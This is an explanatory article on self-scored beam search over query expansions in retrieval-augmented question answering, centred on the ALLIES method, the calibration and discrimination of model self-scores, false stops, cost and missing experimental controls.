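# Self-scored beam search over query expansions: how a language model ranks its own intermediate answers, and how far its scores can be trusted

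## Query expansion, beam search and self-assigned scores

Self-scored beam search over query expansions is a method for answering hard questions with a language model, a program that generates text one word or word fragment (a *token*) at a time. The model writes further queries from the original question, a search engine fetches text for each of them, and the model answers the question again with the new text in its prompt. After each answer, the same model scores how likely that answer is to be right. These scores determine which lines of inquiry continue, which end, and when the search stops and returns an answer. *ALLIES* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the clearest version. No outside judge checks the answers, so the result depends heavily on the model's scores.

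### Why one query can miss the evidence

A language model on its own answers from the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, which is incomplete. Retrieval-augmented question answering also gives the model passages from a collection such as Wikipedia. A *retriever* ranks the passages by how closely they match a query, and the system adds the top few to the model's prompt along with the question. The model then acts as the *reader* and writes an answer from them. In the simplest setup, the query is the question itself.

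Retrieval can fail because the relevant page uses different terms from the question, and a retriever that matches terms misses it. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025) uses the established name for this, the vocabulary problem. A worse failure occurs when the question never names the thing the evidence is about, because no choice of synonyms can fix that.

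*HyperProve* (2026), which presents a question-answering system, gives a good example, a question asking for the start date of "the battle of the birthplace of the performer of III". *III* is an album by the drummer Stanton Moore, who comes from New Orleans, so the answer is the start date of the Battle of New Orleans. The question mentions neither Moore nor New Orleans. A rival system, HippoRAG2, ranked passages by surface terms such as "battle" and "birthplace" and answered 1 September 1054. HyperProve broke the question into dependent steps (who performed the album, where that person was born, when the battle there began), used each answer in the next query, and reached the correct date of 14 December 1814.

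This is only one example, chosen by the system's developers, but *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) found the same pattern across whole test sets. Repeated retrieval helped most when answering a question required finding an intermediate link that the question didn't name. It helped little or not at all on simple comparisons, where the extra passages sometimes made results slightly worse.

*Query expansion* means generating further queries from an original question so that retrieval finds evidence the question alone would miss. It began as adding related terms to a query, but language models can also write whole new queries or imagined answer passages to search with. In *ThinkQE*, Lei, Shen and Yates (2025) found that, on questions from seven StackExchange topics, their model-written expansions raised a standard word-matching retriever's average score from 17.0 to 34.9 on a 100-point measure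 of ranking quality. They also found that writing the expansions over several rounds, so that each round could draw on newly retrieved documents, worked better than writing them all at once with the same amount of computing.

Query expansion can cause *topic drift*, which *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2026) describes as an expanded query that no longer represents what the user wanted. Lei and colleagues counter it by repeating the original question inside the growing query. ALLIES instead writes separate *sub-queries*, which leaves the question intact, but a poor sub-query still brings in irrelevant text. The search therefore needs a way to tell useful sub-queries from useless ones.

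### Beam search

Suppose the model writes three sub-queries, gets evidence for each, and answers three times. The search now has three *branches*, each with a *reasoning history* (the sub-queries so far and the evidence found for each), a current answer, and a score for that answer. Each branch can split into three in the next round. After four rounds there would be 81 branches, and the model would have written and scored 120 answers in total.

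Beam search limits the number of answers by pruning. Each round generates continuations of every surviving branch, scores them, keeps the best few and drops the rest. The number it keeps is the *beam width*. With a width of 2, the same four rounds generate at most 21 answers, three in the first round and six in each of the others.

Beam search saves computation by dropping branches, but it never returns to them, so it isn't guaranteed to find the right answer even if one of the early branches would have led there. A beam of width 1 follows only the highest-scoring continuation at each step. A wider beam tolerates more scoring mistakes but takes more computation.

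The score that guides a search is called its *heuristic*. A route planner can use the straight-line distance to the destination, which it computes from the map. Question answering has no comparable measure, because computing the distance to the right answer would require already knowing it. A self-scored search uses a number from the model itself as its heuristic.

The self-score is an imperfect heuristic because it rates the branch's current answer, while a heuristic should estimate where the branch is heading. In the album example, a branch that has reached Stanton Moore is on the right track, but its current answer is probably still a wrong date. An accurate score for that answer would be low, so the search might prune the branch.

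### Three kinds of self-score

The most direct kind of self-assigned score is the *verbalized score*. After answering, the model is prompted for its confidence and writes a number such as "0.8" or "80" as ordinary text. This works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that expose only text. The scores can be very coarse, though. In the experiments of *TASR* (2026), which proposes a rule for when to stop retrieving, 96.5% of the verbalized scores under the main prompt were 5, so no threshold could separate those answers.

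*P(True)* avoids the written number. A prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct, True or False. The software then reads the probabilities that the model assigns to those two words as the next token, and ignores which word it would actually print. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probability over spelling variants of each word and computes

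P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

If "True" gets 0.60, "False" gets 0.20 and other tokens get the rest, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. This score varies continuously, unlike a verbalized score, but it requires access to token probabilities.

The third kind is the *likelihood* of the generated text, which is calculated from the probabilities the model gave each token as it wrote the answer. Multiplying these probabilities penalizes long answers, so a common correction takes the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. This can change the ranking. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36, while a six-token answer with a probability of 0.8 for every token has a product of 0.26, so the short answer ranks higher. After the correction, the scores are 0.71 for the short answer and 0.80 for the long one, so the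 long answer ranks higher.

Likelihood needs no second prompt, but it measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to truth. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about Shakespeare to which "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are the same answer. Both should get the same score for correctness, but their token probabilities can differ, so Lamb and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning before scoring them.

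### Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

A score can be well calibrated, good at discrimination, or both. *Calibration* means that scores match how often answers are correct, so about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the scores' actual values. A scorer that gave every correct answer 0.02 and every incorrect one 0.01 would discriminate perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

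The table below is invented. It has two scorers and two questions, one easy for the model and one hard, with five candidate answers per question.

| Question | Candidate | Correct? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | E1 | yes | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Easy | E2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Easy | E3 | yes | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Easy | E4 | yes | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Easy | E5 | no | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Hard | H1 | yes | 0.20 | 0.94 |
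| Hard | H2 | no | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Hard | H3 | no | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Hard | H4 | no | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Hard | H5 | no | 0.20 | 0.90 |

*Invented data, for illustration only.*

Scorer A is perfectly calibrated. Four of the five answers it scored 0.80 are correct, as is one of the five it scored 0.20. Scorer B is badly overconfident. Its average score is 0.945, but half of its answers are wrong. The usual measure of such gaps is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the difference between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. With ten equal bins, scorer A has an ECE of 0 and scorer B has an ECE of 0.445.

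The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table has five correct and five incorrect answers, which form 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scorer B ranks 24 of them correctly (all except H1 against E5), so its AUROC is 0.96. Scorer A ranks 16 correctly, scores 8 as ties and ranks 1 incorrectly, so its AUROC is 0.80.

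Scorer A has an AUROC of 0.80, but all 16 of its wins compare an answer to the easy question with an answer to the hard one. It gives tied scores to answers to the same question, so its AUROC among those is 0.5, while scorer B's is 1.0. Scorer A's scores therefore show only which questions the model is good at. The example comes from a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025), which argues for measuring *within-question discrimination* by counting only pairs of answers to the same question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same restriction and calls the result within-question AUROC.

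### Pruning and stopping need different things

A self-scored search uses its scores in two places, and the demands differ.

Pruning compares candidates for the same question, so only the order of their scores matters. If a scorer added 0.1 to every score on a particular question, the same branches would survive. Choosing the final answer from the last beam works the same way. Both steps therefore need scores that discriminate between candidates for the same question, but those scores don't need to be calibrated.

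The search stops when the best score so far reaches a fixed threshold, which is the same for every question. The extra 0.1 could therefore end the search too early. A threshold of 0.8 works only if answers that score 0.8 or more are correct about as often as the designer assumed. A *false stop* occurs when a wrong answer's score reaches the threshold and ends the search.

This example uses the two invented scorers in a search with a beam width of 2 and a threshold of 0.8. In the first case, all five candidates for the hard question appear in the same round. Scorer B always keeps H1, the only correct candidate. Scorer A gives all five the same score, so its scores can't guide pruning. If it breaks ties at random, H1 survives two times out of five.

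Under the stopping rule, scorer A lets the search end on the easy question, where its pick is right four times in five, as its score of 0.80 indicates. Some of these stops are still false, but calibration makes their rate predictable. On the hard question, scorer A's scores stay at 0.20, so the search continues. Scorer B's scores are always high enough to stop the search. If the first round on the hard question finds only H2 and H3, the search stops and returns H2 with a score of 0.93. Scorer B's flawless ranking cannot help here, because the search ends before it can find H1, which might have appeared in round three.

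Scorer B's fault is easier to fix than scorer A's. Given a set of answers with known labels, one can fit a rising curve that converts raw scores into observed frequencies. For the scores in the table, the curve would map 0.93 and below to 0, 0.94 and 0.95 to 0.5, and everything above to 1. Scorer B could then also be used to decide when to stop. *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts from a partial run whether an AI agent will succeed, notes that this kind of rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged and only gives thresholds a consistent meaning. It cannot help scorer A, because equal scores stay equal under any curve.

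Rescaling can drastically change which candidates pass a threshold. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined mathematics traces in which a cutoff of 0.7 on the raw verbalized scores let through 75% of the candidates, at 59% accuracy. After rescaling, the same cutoff let through 14%, at 91% accuracy. Rescaling requires labelled answers to similar questions, and Xi and colleagues warn that a curve fitted on one kind of question transfers poorly to others.

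Stopping requires trustworthy scores only at and above the threshold. In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) studied programs that language models write to operate software tools. A model checked each program against a list of requirements and scored it from 1 to 10. With two of the smaller models, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-27B, using these scores to choose the best of five programs worked no better than using the model's plain self-rating. Yet when the same two models revised a program repeatedly and could stop early at a score of 10, success rose from 0.50 and 0.46 for a single attempt to 0.85 and 0.84, respectively. LeVine and colleagues' explanation is that selection needs scores that track correctness over the whole range, whereas stopping needs only the top score to be reliable. The revising models also received itemized feedback on what was wrong, which may account for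 most of the gain. Still, the result shows that a procedure can work with scores too poor for choosing among candidates if it uses them only to decide when to stop.

Good calibration also does not guarantee good selection. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four scoring methods, and the best calibrated was the least useful for choosing among answers to the same question. Neither a self-score's ECE nor its AUROC pooled over many questions is therefore enough to show how well a beam search would prune with that score.

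## How the ALLIES algorithm searches and scores

ALLIES uses one verbalized score for both pruning and stopping. Sun and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft built it on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, and didn't train the model further. Apart from the retriever, the system is a few prompts and a short program that runs them in a fixed order.

### The state and the search loop

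The program stores each line of search as a *state* ⟨q, Q, E, r, s⟩, where q is the original question, Q the sub-queries so far, E the evidence found for each sub-query, r the current answer and s its score. A state is a branch plus the question, which is the same in every state.

Every search begins with two states. In one, the model answers from memory, with no sub-queries or evidence. In the other, the program uses the question as a search query, and the model answers with the retrieved evidence in its prompt. The model scores both answers, but both states go forward whatever their scores. If the first retrieval returns misleading evidence, the search still has a branch without it.

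The program then works in rounds:

1. For each state in the beam, the model writes up to K sub-queries.
2. For each sub-query, the program fetches evidence and adds it to the branch's history. The model answers the original question again from the whole history and scores the new answer. The result is a new state.
3. The program keeps the B new states with the highest scores. It deletes the other new states and all the states from the round before.
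4. If any remaining state has a score of at least S, the search ends. Otherwise another round begins, up to a limit of D rounds.

When the search ends, the program returns the highest-scoring answer in the last beam.

The program checks the threshold only at the end of a round, so a starting answer can't end the search, even with a score of 1.0. Because of the deletion in step 3, an answer from an earlier round survives only if a later state produces it again. Suppose the best answer after the first round is correct and scores 0.75, and the best answer after the second round is wrong and scores 0.6. If the second round is the last, the program returns the wrong answer because it no longer has the correct one.

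Sun and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties in step 3, although ties are likely when the model writes scores such as 0.7 and 0.8. The program doesn't merge duplicates either, so with a beam width of 2, both surviving states can hold the same answer.

### From a sub-query to a new answer

The prompt for writing sub-queries contains the original question and the branch's history. It instructs the model to write a list of questions, ranked by importance, that would help answer the original question and cover different aspects of it.

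The program doesn't use this ranking. It runs every sub-query on the list and gives none of them a numerical score. The only measure of a sub-query is the score of the answer that follows it. This measure is rough because the answer draws on everything the branch has found so far, so a redundant sub-query on a branch that already has good evidence can lead to the same answer and the same high score as a useful one. In one search shown by Sun and colleagues, the question is who led the soldiers in ending the raid on the Harpers Ferry arsenal, and one sub-query repeats it by asking for the name of the leader who did this.

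To fetch evidence, the program uses a *dense retriever*. Two neural networks, E_Q and E_D, turn the query q and each document d into lists of numbers, and the retriever ranks documents by the inner product

s(q, d) = E_Q(q)ᵀ E_D(d).

This retriever can find a passage that uses different terms from the query, unlike one that matches words. The collection was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into about 21 million documents. Sun and colleagues trained a separate retriever for each of their three question sets. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine, the top-ranked document contained the answer for 46% of questions, and at least one of the top five did for 69%.

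The model reads the retrieved documents and writes out the facts relevant to the question, and the program stores this extract in the state as evidence instead of the documents themselves. The extraction prompt contains the original question but not the sub-query, which could be a problem for questions that depend on an intermediate fact. In the earlier example about the album *III*, the search has to find that Stanton Moore comes from New Orleans. A model given only Moore's page and a question about the start of a battle might leave that fact out. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

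ALLIES can also run without retrieval. In this variant, the model writes a short background document from memory, a technique from an earlier system called GENREAD, and the program stores the document as evidence. The published settings use this variant for two of the three question sets, so the same model writes the evidence, the answers and the scores for those questions.

The answering prompt contains the full history of sub-queries and evidence and limits the answer to "just one entity". A short answer is easy to mark against a benchmark, but it gives the scoring step only a name or date, with no reasoning to check.

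### The scoring prompt

The scoring prompt contains the question, the candidate answer and the branch's history. It asks for the probability that the candidate is the true answer, based on the evidence and the model's own reasoning, as a number between 0 and 1. It also describes what the numbers should mean:

| Score | Meaning given in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Substantial evidence that the answer is incorrect |
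| 0.3 to 0.5 | Leaning towards incorrect, without concrete evidence |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Leaning towards correct, without concrete evidence |
| Above 0.7 | Substantial evidence that the answer is correct |

An answer that offers no clear solution should get 0. This rule keeps replies such as "unknown" from surviving, but it also gives 0 to a branch that has just found a necessary fact and can't answer yet.

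Although the model is prompted for a probability, the score bands mostly describe how strong the evidence is. How often answers in a given band are correct depends on the model and the questions, so the prompt does not make the scores calibrated.

The stopping threshold of 0.8 lies inside the top band, and the prompt describes every score in that band the same way. When an answer has substantial evidence, the prompt gives the model no basis for choosing between 0.75, which would continue the search, and 0.85, which would stop it.

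The model scores each answer in a separate call, which includes neither the other candidates nor evidence from other branches. If a passage retrieved on one branch refutes another branch's answer, the refuted answer keeps its score. Pruning therefore compares scores that are based on different evidence.

### The published settings

Sun and colleagues used these settings for Natural Questions and two other sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and WebQ:

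| Setting | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping threshold (S) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Beam width (B) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum rounds (D) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sub-queries per state (K) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Source of evidence | Retrieved, top 2 documents | Written by the model | Written by the model |

The searches are small. On Natural Questions, the two starting states lead to four answers in the first round, and pruning removes two. If neither remaining answer scores at least 0.8, a second round produces four more answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. The search always ends after the second round, so the threshold can affect the result only after the first round.

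On TriviaQA, neither the beam width nor the threshold has any effect, because there is only one round and pruning never removes the answer with the highest score. ALLIES therefore amounts to generating four answers and returning the one the model scores highest.

### The driver's-licence example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "when was the first driver's license required?" The benchmark's answer is 1 January 1904, when Britain's Motor Car Act 1903 took effect. Asked directly, the model answered "1903". With ordinary retrieval, it answered "July 1913", the month New Jersey began requiring an examination of all drivers. Both starting states of the search therefore probably held wrong answers.

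Their figure shows three of the later states:

| Round shown | Sub-query | Evidence | Answer | Score | Decision in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Which country first required a licence? | Infers that nobody needed one until the Motor Car Act in 1903 | 1903 | 0.8 | Below threshold, continue |
| Later | When did the UK make licences mandatory, and what was the minimum age? | The requirement began on 1 January 1904 | January 1, 1904 | 0.9 | Above threshold, stop |
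| Later | Which state first required car registration, and when? | New York, in 1901 | 1901 | 0.7 | Below threshold, continue |

The sub-query in the earlier round helped by leading to Britain, but the evidence extracted for it introduced a mistake. The Act became law in August 1903 and took effect more than four months later, but the model's extract treated the year of the Act as the year of the requirement. The scoring prompt then included this extract, which supports "1903", so a high score was to be expected. The next sub-query asked when Britain had made licences mandatory, and its evidence gave the right date.

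"1903" is wrong according to the benchmark, though it could be defended because Prussia made licences compulsory in September 1903, before Britain did. But the evidence in the figure concerns the British Act, so the branch didn't get its answer from the Prussian date.

The figure conflicts with the published pseudocode, which ends the search when a score is at least S. S was 0.8 for all three question sets, so a score of 0.8 should end the search, but the figure labels it as below the threshold and shows the search continuing.

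The round with "1903" must be the first. Its state contains a sub-query written by the model, so it can't be a starting state, and with a limit of two rounds, only the first can have another round after it. Under the pseudocode, the search would have ended there, before the model wrote the sub-query that found 1 January 1904. The program would have returned "1903" unless another state in the same round had an equal or higher score.

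The figure may be only schematic, or Sun and colleagues may have run a stricter comparison. Their prose describes the search as ending when a score exceeds the 0.8 threshold, so a score of exactly 0.8 wouldn't end it. Anyone who reimplements ALLIES has to choose between "at least 0.8" and "more than 0.8", and the choice matters because all the scores in the paper's examples are multiples of 0.1. If the model always writes scores in that form, the first rule stops the search at 0.8, while the second stops it only at 0.9 or above.

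The stricter rule would also continue the search past some correct answers. In the Harpers Ferry search, ALLIES returned Colonel Robert E. Lee, which is correct but scored 0.8, the same as "1903".

### False stops

Under the pseudocode, the driver's-licence search ends in a false stop. Luo (2026), in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, explains why such errors matter more than a scorer's average performance suggests. If s_t is the score after round t and θ is the threshold, the search stops at

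τ = min{t : s_t ≥ θ},

the first round in which the score reaches the threshold. Scores after that round have no influence, however accurate they would have been. A scorer that is right about nine states out of ten can still ruin a search if its one mistake comes early. In ALLIES, s_t is the highest score in the beam, so each additional answer in a round is another chance for a false stop.

Luo measured this with Search-R1, a model trained to decide when to search. After each retrieval, a second, smaller model scored whether the evidence was sufficient and ended the search if the score passed a threshold. On 800 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require evidence from more than one article, the smaller model ended 69 searches early. Luo counted a stop as safe only if a fixed answering prompt could already produce the correct answer from the evidence retrieved so far, and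 27 of the 69 stops (39%) failed this test.

These unsafe stops reduced accuracy surprisingly little, because many of the searches would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. Of the 800 questions, six changed from right to wrong because of the judge, and one changed from wrong to right. A false stop reduces accuracy only if a longer search would have found and returned the right answer, as in the driver's-licence example. Otherwise it saves computation, but the user still gets a wrong answer with a high score attached.

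Luo's judge was a separate model with its own training, so the 39% is not an estimate for ALLIES. Two other findings from the same work apply more directly to any search with a fixed threshold. In an exploratory test, training a judge on labels of "sufficient" or "insufficient" improved its ranking of states, raising average precision from 0.73 to 0.83. Yet accuracy with this judge fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, because it stopped too many searches too soon. Luo also set the final judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its stop decisions were correct on a validation set, but only 62% were correct on the 800 test questions. The validation figure came from 11 decisions, which is too few to rely on.

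Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 throughout. They tried several beam widths and depths on Natural Questions but reported no results for other thresholds, so their experiments don't show how often a score of 0.8 ends a search on a wrong answer.

A false stop often follows from partial evidence. In the driver's-licence search, the first-round evidence named the right law but not the date it took effect. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, argue that a stopping rule should check whether the search has found every fact the question requires, because a model can be confident with only some of them. They compared their rule with one in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, ran the search and judged whether its own evidence was sufficient. The search stopped when the probability of "Yes" passed 0.95. Even at that threshold, the self-judging rule stopped too early on some HotpotQA questions. Answers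 under Roh and Han's rule scored 1.9 points higher on F1, a 100-point measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

A second experiment by Roh and Han shows how much accuracy can be lost by stopping too early. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose when to stop searching. On 511 of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, it stopped before the search had found evidence for every required fact. Forcing it to continue on those questions until the evidence was complete, or until it had used eight rounds, raised accuracy from 16.2% to 32.3%. Most of this gain came from searching longer, since running all eight rounds regardless of the evidence gave 31.1%. This model had no score threshold, but the loss is of the same kind as in a false stop.

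Raising the threshold until false stops disappear only solves part of the problem, because a search can also continue past a correct answer. Luo examined 200 Search-R1 searches and found that 27% of retrievals happened after the evidence was already sufficient for a correct answer. For 60 questions, this only wasted computation, but for another ten, the final answer was wrong even though a correct one had been available earlier. ALLIES can also lose a correct answer this way, since each round deletes the answers from the previous one.

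*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that dropping the threshold and letting the model decide when it has enough evidence would help. The agents it studied judged the evidence they retrieved but rarely acted on those judgements when deciding whether to stop. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when explicitly permitted to answer without evidence, but did so regardless of what it had found. The smaller agents, when told their search budget, simply answered at the limit. A stopping rule enforced by software generally worked better, although Qwen2.5-7B beat it in one exploratory comparison by stopping early indiscriminately. ALLIES already enforces its rule in software, so a high score always ends the search, even when the score is wrong.

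### What a search costs

Sun and colleagues report that ALLIES makes 19 calls to the language model and 5 retrievals per question on Natural Questions. Both numbers follow from the algorithm and settings if the model always writes two sub-queries and extracts the facts from both retrieved documents in one call.

The starting state without evidence requires two calls, one to answer and one to score. The starting state with evidence requires a third call to extract the facts, so the two states require five calls in total. In the first round, each state requires one call to write its two sub-queries, and each sub-query requires three calls, to extract, answer and score. The round therefore takes 2 × (1 + 2 × 3) = 14 calls.

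| Stage | Model calls | Retrievals |
|---|---|---|
| Two starting states | 5 | 1 |
| First round | 14 | 4 |
| **Total after one round** | **19** | **5** |
| Second round | 14 | 4 |
| **Total after two rounds** | **33** | **9** |

Six of the 19 calls produce scores. The average call uses 352 tokens, so each question takes 6,688 in total. That is nine times the 744 tokens of a single answer with five retrieved documents, and over a hundred times the 54 tokens of a direct answer. MCR, a method that generates several chains of reasoning and then reasons over all of them, uses far more, at 36,348 tokens.

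The program never checks the starting answers against the threshold, so 19 calls is also the minimum for a search under these assumptions. A question that the model can answer from memory takes as many calls as any other that ends after one round. Checking the starting answers would let easy questions finish after 5 calls, but it would add another opportunity for a false stop. In the driver's-licence example, the model's direct answer was already "1903".

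The reported number of calls matches a search of one round, although the settings allow two. Sun and colleagues don't explain this, but they may have counted the calls for one round and presented that as typical. If so, a search that uses both rounds makes 33 calls and 9 retrievals, which is about 75% more calls than reported.

The other possibility is that 19 is a measured average over the Natural Questions test set. If a share p of the searches went to a second round, the average would be 19 + 14p calls, which rounds to 19 only if p is below about 3.6%, so more than 96% of searches would have reached the threshold after one round. Sun and colleagues say early stopping is the main reason changing the maximum depth had little effect, which fits with frequent stops but doesn't establish a rate this high. Since ALLIES matched an accepted answer on only 38% of these questions, at least 60% of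 the stops would have been on answers the benchmark marks wrong. The benchmark rejects some correct answers for their wording, but probably not enough to explain so large a share.

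## What ALLIES's own experiments show about its scores

Sun and colleagues tested ALLIES mainly by counting how many questions it answered correctly. The scores affect that count, but so do the retriever, the extracted evidence and the number of attempts at an answer. They examined the scores themselves in only one small experiment.

### Accuracy against other methods

The tests covered all 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, all 2,032 in WebQ, and a random 1,000 of the 11,313 in TriviaQA. Sun and colleagues call the setting zero-shot because they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo no worked examples, although they had fine-tuned a retriever on each dataset's training questions. They re-ran several rival methods with the same model and retrievers. The results date from 2023, so the gaps between methods matter more than the absolute numbers.

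The main measure is *exact match*, the percentage of answers identical to one of the benchmark's accepted answers, ignoring case, punctuation and articles.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 20.8 | 49.2 | 20.8 |
| Retrieval with the question, top 5 documents | 29.4 | 52.7 | 18.5 |
| GENREAD (the model reads a document it wrote) | 31.1 | 59.3 | 19.1 |
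| Self-Ask (the model asks itself follow-up questions) | 26.4 | 59.4 | 15.1 |
| MCR (several chains of reasoning) | 27.1 | not run | not run |
| ALLIES | 38.0 | 61.4 | 28.2 |

ALLIES beat the best of these baselines by 6.9 points on Natural Questions, 2.0 on TriviaQA and 7.4 on WebQ.

ALLIES's lead over Self-Ask on TriviaQA amounts to 20 questions and could be chance. It would be significant on a standard paired test only if one method was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 104 of the 1,000 questions, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often that happened. On F1, which measures word overlap, ALLIES and GENREAD were practically tied at 70.8 and 70.7.

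ALLIES's lead on WebQ depends on the choice of baseline. *Generate rather than Retrieve* (2022), which introduced GENREAD, reports 24.6 on WebQ with InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. *BeamSearchQA* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the ALLIES paper, lists that result, but the final version lists only the re-run, which scored 19.1. Against the published figure, ALLIES leads by 3.6 points instead of 7.4. The re-run may still be fair, since the six small open models in *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) scored only 14.5 to 20.3 on WebQ when they read generated documents.

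ALLIES's lead over GENREAD on Natural Questions, about 250 questions, is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from how the answers are worded, because the lead shrinks to 3.0 points on F1. ALLIES's prompt includes an instruction to answer with "just one entity", which GENREAD's published prompt lacks. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) shows how much wording can matter. On 301 questions from Natural Questions, InstructGPT scored 12.6 by exact match and 71.4 by human judgement. Adding 64 worked examples to its prompt raised exact match by 21.3 points but human judgement by only 4.4, so most of the apparent improvement was in the form of the answers.

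Exact match can also be a misleading check on a score. In the Harpers Ferry example, the listed answers are "Brevet Colonel Robert E. Lee" and "First Lieutenant Israel Greene". ALLIES gave "Colonel Robert E. Lee" 0.8 and "First Lieutenant Israel Greene" 0.7, and returned the first. Under strict exact match, the returned answer would be wrong because it lacks the word "Brevet", while the lower-scored answer would be correct. Anyone who measures the scorer against benchmark labels will therefore count some sensible rankings as mistakes.

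### Evidence, coverage and repeated attempts

In one ablation, Sun and colleagues removed the evidence and left only the sub-queries in the prompt. Exact match fell from 38.0 to 22.4 on Natural Questions and to 19.8 on WebQ, close to the 20.8 that a direct answer gets on both. If the rest of the search ran as usual, then generating several answers and picking the highest-scoring one helped very little without new text to read. This is weak evidence against the scorer, because answers from memory alone are probably too alike for the choice to matter much, and the scoring prompt refers to evidence that isn't there.

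ALLIES scored 37.98 on Natural Questions when the model wrote its own background documents, and 38.00 when it used text from Wikipedia. GENREAD, which reads a single model-written document, scored 31.1, so ALLIES beat it by almost seven points without using any outside information.

The sub-queries may not explain this gain either. The paper defines the document-writing function as taking only the original question. If the code follows that definition, every branch gets a document about the same question, and the sub-queries appear only as text in the history. The search then consists of sampling several documents, answering from them, and returning the answer with the highest score. Reliable scores could explain the improvement, but so could having two or three documents in the prompt instead of one.

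Sun and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the percentage of questions for which the retrieved text contained an accepted answer. They present the increase as evidence that the sub-queries find knowledge the original question misses. Their appendix gives the coverage of the original question alone at greater depth, which makes a useful comparison:

| Retrieval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
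|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the coverage test | 59.2 | 64.6 | 70.0 |
| ALLIES | 69.6 | 72.9 | 82.0 |
| Original question, top 5 documents | 68.9 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| Original question, top 20 documents | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

One round of ALLIES on Natural Questions fetches up to ten documents, but retrieving the top five for the original question gives nearly the same coverage. On TriviaQA, the top five give slightly more coverage than ALLIES. On WebQ, ALLIES has higher coverage than even the top 20 documents for the original question, so its sub-queries seem to have found material that the original question misses.

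Higher coverage explains at most part of ALLIES's improvement in accuracy. On Natural Questions, plain retrieval with five documents had almost the same coverage as ALLIES but answered 29.4% of questions correctly, 8.6 points below ALLIES. The difference must arise after retrieval. ALLIES extracts the relevant facts before answering, answers several times from different evidence, and chooses an answer by score. Sun and colleagues didn't test these steps separately, so any of them could be responsible.

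### Controls that would isolate the scorer

ALLIES's experiments don't measure what the scores contribute, because none of them keeps the candidate answers the same and changes only how the program chooses among them. The first three controls below would make that comparison, and the fourth would test whether the search as a whole is worth the computation it requires.

| Control | Change to the system | What the difference would measure |
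|---|---|---|
| Random scores | Shuffle the scores among the answers in each round | Whether the scores choose better than chance |
| Majority vote | Return the most common of the same candidate answers | Whether the scores add anything to simple agreement |
| Oracle scorer | Return a correct answer whenever there is one | How much accuracy a better scorer could add |
| Vote at equal cost | Replace the search with independent answers, up to the same number of tokens | Whether the search beats spending the same computation on a simpler method |

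Shuffling the scores is better than drawing random numbers because it leaves the highest score in the first round unchanged. The search then stops after that round on the same questions as before, and only the choice of answers differs.

The oracle matters because final accuracy is the share of questions with at least one correct candidate multiplied by the *selection accuracy*, which is how often the program picks a correct answer when it has one. The published accuracy of 38.0% on Natural Questions is therefore compatible with either an excellent scorer or a mediocre one. If 40% of the searches ended with a correct candidate, the scorer would have picked correctly in 95% of those searches. If 60% did, it would have picked correctly in only 63% of them.

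On TriviaQA, ALLIES picks one of four answers, so the random, voting and oracle comparisons would have required only saved answers and scores, with no further model calls.

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports controls like these on other methods. The results were very different for Tree of Thoughts and Reflexion, and ALLIES could resemble either. In Tree of Thoughts, the model searches by proposing partial solutions and evaluating them itself. On 100 puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, this method solved 74% with GPT-4 as its own evaluator and none with a random evaluator. In Reflexion, the model criticizes its failed attempts and tries again. An oracle evaluator raised Reflexion's accuracy well above that of majority voting, but GPT-4's own evaluations worked less well than using agreement among sampled answers as the evaluator.

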